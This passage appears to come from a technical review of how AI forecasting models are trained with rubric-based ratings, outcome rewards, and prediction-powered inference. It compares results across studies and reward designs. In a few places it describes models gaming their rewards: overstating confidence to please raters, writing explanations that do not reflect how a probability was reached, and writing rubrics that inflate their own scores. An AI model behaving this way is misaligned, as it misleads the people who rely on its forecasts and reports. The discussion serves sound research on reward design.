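| Rubric training with PPO, no notebook | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Rubric training with GRPO, no notebook | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Notebook and imitation only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Notebook, imitation and rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
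| Notebook, imitation and rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

On Polymarket-Sim, most of the improvement came before any rubric training. The notebook and the imitation stage lowered the Brier score by 0.059, and rubric training lowered it by a further 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO. If the forecasts before and after rubric training typically differed by 0.2, MacKay's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 0.018 for 126 questions, so neither gain from rubric training is convincing.

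The gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench with PPO is about three standard errors, which is much better evidence, though correlated outcomes on some questions, such as those about temperatures in the same week, weaken it somewhat. PPO also did not improve results on FutureX, where the model scored 81.1% on the easiest questions both before and after rubric training. GRPO did better than PPO on FutureX and worse on the other two tests, and the paper gives no reason to expect that pattern.

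Chai and colleagues also point out that the PPO model was right on all 26 questions where it was at least 90% confident. A model that was right 95% of the time at that level of confidence would have a 26% chance of getting all 26 right.

Some of the improvement may come from market prices. Under the rubric, a market price counts as a good starting point for a probability, and the models could look up prices during the test. In one case, the GRPO model raised its forecast from 4% to 94% after reading about the plot of a television episode and finding a high price on Polymarket. Learning to check the price can raise both a model's rubric score and its accuracy, but none of the models was more accurate than the price.

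The study also can't show that rubrics are better than outcomes, because every reinforcement-learning run used the rubric. Training a copy of the model on outcomes would have been a practical comparison, since the training questions the researchers generated themselves resolved only three to seven days after the forecast date.

### Does better reasoning lead to better forecasts?

Chai and colleagues justify their rubric with an analysis of 150 forecasts by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions. They looked for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Forecasts with these errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, but the errors may also have been harmless. In that case, penalizing them would make the reasoning tidier without improving the forecasts.

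The sample is too small to decide between these explanations. If half of the 150 forecasts contained errors and the forecasts were independent, a difference in accuracy of up to about 15 percentage points could be due to chance. If errors lowered accuracy from 75% to 70%, a developer would need about 1,250 forecasts with errors and 1,250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Comparing accuracy also wouldn't reveal an error that moves a forecast from 70% to 95%, because both forecasts predict the same outcome.

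Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, provide a larger test. Their system gives a model a question that has already resolved and lets it read only articles from before a simulated forecast date. Another program then uses later articles to reconstruct which events led to the outcome. The researchers measured two qualities of each forecast:

- source precision, the share of the forecast's sources that also appear in the later reconstruction;
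- key-event recall, the share of the five most important events that the model had included in its own diagram of causes.

The table covers 525 forecasts per setting, from six models.

| Setting | Measure | Correct forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram, no search | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no diagram | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |
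| Search and diagram | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |

The 14.6-point gap in source precision suggests that some reasoning faults matter and that outcomes can reveal them, given enough cases. The other gaps are small. Asking for a diagram also didn't help the models choose the right answer. They were right 68.8% of the time with search alone and 64.4% of the time with search and a diagram. This supports the harmless-fault explanation for at least some criteria, since a rubric that rewarded explicit causal diagrams could favor the less accurate setup.

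Even the large gap should be interpreted with caution, because the later reconstruction starts from the known outcome. Suppose a model expects a candidate to lose and cites articles about the candidate's weak campaign. The reconstruction will probably include those articles if the candidate loses, but probably not if the candidate wins. The forecast therefore gets a higher source score when it is correct, even if the research was equally good in both cases. Human reviewers also rejected 23% of the 492 reconstructed events they checked because of factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the reconstructions as approximate.

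A judge also sees only the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation may not be faithful, because a forecasting system can reach a conclusion that its earlier steps don't support. Training on a rubric could improve the explanation without changing the process that produces the probability.

Poor criteria can mislead a capable judge. In *RubricBench* (2026), the same judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate when they used criteria written by people instead of by language models, reaching roughly 85%. Accuracy was measured against human standards, so outcomes are still needed to establish whether human criteria predict events.

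### Using outcomes to choose the rubric

UniPat AI's forecasting system, Echo, uses outcomes to select its criteria. UniPat AI (2026) describes the method in a press release, and Machine Heart's *Echo* adds some details. The selection works as follows:

1. Language models propose rubrics for a subject such as politics.
2. A judge uses each rubric to score the reasoning of several forecasting models, which produces a ranking.
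3. The system compares this ranking with one based on how well the same models forecast real events.
4. It revises the rubrics to bring the two rankings closer together.
5. The best rubric then supplies the reward for new forecasts, without waiting for those events to resolve.

Outcomes determine what counts as good reasoning, but they are not used to reward individual forecasts. The rubric for politics has 20 criteria, including whether the model recognizes that the absence of news can be evidence and whether it distinguishes what officials say from what they do.

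This addresses the main weakness of DeepForecaster's rubric, which nobody fitted to outcomes. But a search through many rubrics can find a good match by luck. If the search used the 12 models on UniPat's public leaderboard, the best of 100 worthless and unrelated rubrics would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 with the true ranking. A developer can guard against this by testing the chosen rubric on models and events not used in the search.

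A real correlation between reasoning scores and forecast accuracy across models can also mislead. Stronger models may both forecast better and write more organized explanations, so scoring explanations for organization would rank the models correctly. But rewarding a weaker model for organization would not give it the stronger model's knowledge. A better test is whether the same model forecasts more accurately when its reasoning scores higher.

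*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for models that divide a task into smaller ones. During training, the system copies the situation at the start of a subtask and lets the model attempt it several times. It checks which attempts succeed, then rewards the model for writing rubrics that score the successes above the failures. Comparing attempts at the same subtask keeps the difficulty constant. The system avoids rewarding both the rubrics and the work for the overall result, because the same model produces both and could learn to write rubrics that inflate its own scores.

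This is harder to do for forecasts, because every attempt at one election forecast is scored against the same outcome, which depends partly on luck. The rubric would have to match rankings averaged over many events.

UniPat reports that its model, EchoZ-1.0, came first on the company's own leaderboard with 1034.2 Elo points, against 1032.2 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. Elo points measure success in head-to-head comparisons, and on the scale used in chess, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time. The company doesn't compare EchoZ with a copy trained on outcomes or on an unselected rubric, so the ranking provides little evidence about whether the selection helped.

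### Correcting many ratings with a few outcomes

A developer can keep imperfect ratings and use outcomes to measure how wrong they are. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. As *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, it makes an estimate from cases without known outcomes, then removes the bias by using cases with known outcomes:

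estimate = average predicted outcome over all cases + average of (actual − predicted) where the outcome is known

Suppose a chatbot has recommended products to 10,000 buyers, and a reward model predicts that 62% of the products will suit the buyer. The developer picks 300 of these buyers at random and finds out whether the products suited them. The reward model had predicted 60% for this group, but the actual figure was 48%. The model overestimated by 12 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 62 − 12 = 50%.

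Why not just use the 48% from the 300 buyers? The combined estimate is more precise if the predictions are informative. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.7 with the predictions. If the predictions are on the right scale, they have a standard deviation of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and their errors have one of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.357. The variance of the estimate is then

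0.35² / 10,000 + 0.357² / 300 ≈ 0.00044

Outcomes alone would need 0.5² / 0.00044 ≈ 570 cases to be as precise. The standard error falls from 2.9 percentage points to 2.1.

Almost all of the remaining variance comes from the 300 outcomes. Even with unlimited ratings, the estimate would be no more precise than one based on 300 / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 590 outcomes, so the quality of the predictions matters much more than their number.

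| Correlation between prediction and outcome | 300 outcomes and 10,000 predictions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 330 outcomes |
| 0.5 | about 400 outcomes |
| 0.7 | about 570 outcomes |
| 0.9 | about 1,400 outcomes |

In forecasting, the randomness of outcomes limits how closely ratings can correlate with them. If the true chances of events range evenly from 0 to 100%, even a perfect forecast has a correlation of only 0.58 with what happens. At that correlation, the method makes 300 outcomes worth about 440. It should be more useful where a good rater can be nearly certain, such as when judging whether a product is suitable.

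Poor predictions can even make the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance when a model judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. If half of the correct verdicts are "yes" and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the variance of the correction equals the judge's error rate divided by the number of known outcomes. For outcomes alone, the variance is 0.25 divided by the same number. Using a judge that is wrong 30% of the time therefore gives a less precise estimate than using the outcomes alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives weak predictions less weight. With the best weight, 300 outcomes and this judge's verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 355 outcomes alone.

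*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied the correction to ranked lists, such as search results. It used a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of labels from a language model, and tested the result on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems. Because the human labels are ratings, the corrected score estimates how people would rate the lists. To estimate what will happen to users, a developer would need to replace the human labels with realized outcomes.

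The known outcomes also have to come from a random sample, or from one where the developer knows each case's chance of selection. If the 300 buyers had all contacted customer service, the measured error would probably be too large. Biopsy results have the same problem, because doctors choose which patients get a biopsy. A developer could randomly select some low-risk patients for a repeat scan, which is easier to justify than an unnecessary biopsy.

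### From correcting an average to training a model

These applications evaluate systems rather than train them, and training needs more than a correct average. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's average reward, so taking 12 points off every rating doesn't change how much weight each output gets. The correction has to identify which outputs are rated too high relative to the others.

Suppose the 300 known cases contain 150 confident recommendations and 150 cautious ones. The ratings overestimate the confident ones by 16 points and the cautious ones by 8. A developer could subtract the two errors separately, which would stop rewarding confidence for its own sake. But with an error deviation of 0.357, the difference between the two corrections has a standard error of

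0.357 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 0.041

The overall error of 12 points is nearly six standard errors from zero, but the 8-point difference is just under 1.96 standard errors. Correcting for five or ten features of the output would require far more outcomes.

The developer could also apply the formula to the model's training updates. Each update would use ratings for all outputs, then add a correction from the outputs with known outcomes. These updates would move the model in the right direction on average if all the outputs came from the current model and those with known outcomes were a random sample of them. Late outcomes make it hard to use only the current model's outputs, because they belong to outputs from an older model. If training has since increased the raters' bias, corrections based on the old outputs would be too small.

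### Dividing the work between the signals

Developers can also use the two signals for different purposes. The table lists three arrangements and the closest existing tests.

| Arrangement | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes reward accuracy, ratings reward conduct | Turtel and colleagues (2025) added penalties for garbled answers to a Brier-score reward; Sun and colleagues added a reasoning score to trading profit | Turtel and colleagues also enlarged the training set, and Sun and colleagues covered only four months of trading |
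| Ratings act as a veto | Chai and colleagues gave −1 for serious violations | The veto applied to rubric scores instead of outcome rewards, and no version of the model trained without it |
| Ratings first, outcomes later | Xiao and colleagues taught Trading-R1 to structure and support its reports before rewarding its decisions | The researchers changed the decision reward along with the order of training |

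The first arrangement has the best support. In the Chinese market, adding a reasoning score to profit kept explanations tied to the evidence without reducing returns. For forecasts, though, a developer who simply adds the two rewards can undo the honesty of the Brier score. Suppose raters slightly prefer confident forecasts, and overstating a probability by d raises the rating by 0.1 × d. The overstatement worsens the expected Brier score by d², so the net gain is

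0.1 × d − d²

This is highest at d = 0.05. The model will learn to say 75% when it believes 70%, even though the overstatement earns only 0.005 points from the raters. The distortion is half the strength of the raters' preference, so a weaker preference reduces it but doesn't remove it.

To avoid this, the developer can ask the judge about things that don't depend on the stated probability, such as whether the sources exist and the answer is readable. Hiding the probability from the judge also helps, although the wording may still reveal it. DeepForecaster's rubric would be a poor choice for simple addition because one of its five parts rates the probability directly.

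A veto prevents good writing from earning extra reward. A forecast would get its negative Brier score if it passed the check and −1 if it failed. But false alarms could make the model timid. If the model believes 70%, that forecast has an expected reward of −0.21, and a forecast of 50% has one of −0.25. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the 70% forecasts for lack of support and none of the 50% ones. The expected reward for saying 70% falls to

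0.95 × (−0.21) − 0.05 ≈ −0.25

and the incentive to give the more informative forecast has almost disappeared. A veto is therefore safest for violations that a judge can establish with little doubt, such as a quotation that does not appear in the cited source. It is also a reasonable place to block actions that could influence the event itself, which call for an overseer's approval whatever the later result.

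The best way to handle the delay in outcomes is to train on ratings first and add outcomes later. The model can learn to search, cite sources and state a usable probability while the first questions are still open. Once they resolve, the developer can use the outcomes to improve calibration. DeepForecaster would be a good candidate for this second stage, since most of its training questions have resolved.

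The second stage could damage what the model learned in the first, just as training on profit alone damaged the explanations of Sun and colleagues' model. To reduce this risk, a developer can keep the checks on sources and readability when the outcome rewards begin, and drop only the ratings of the probability.
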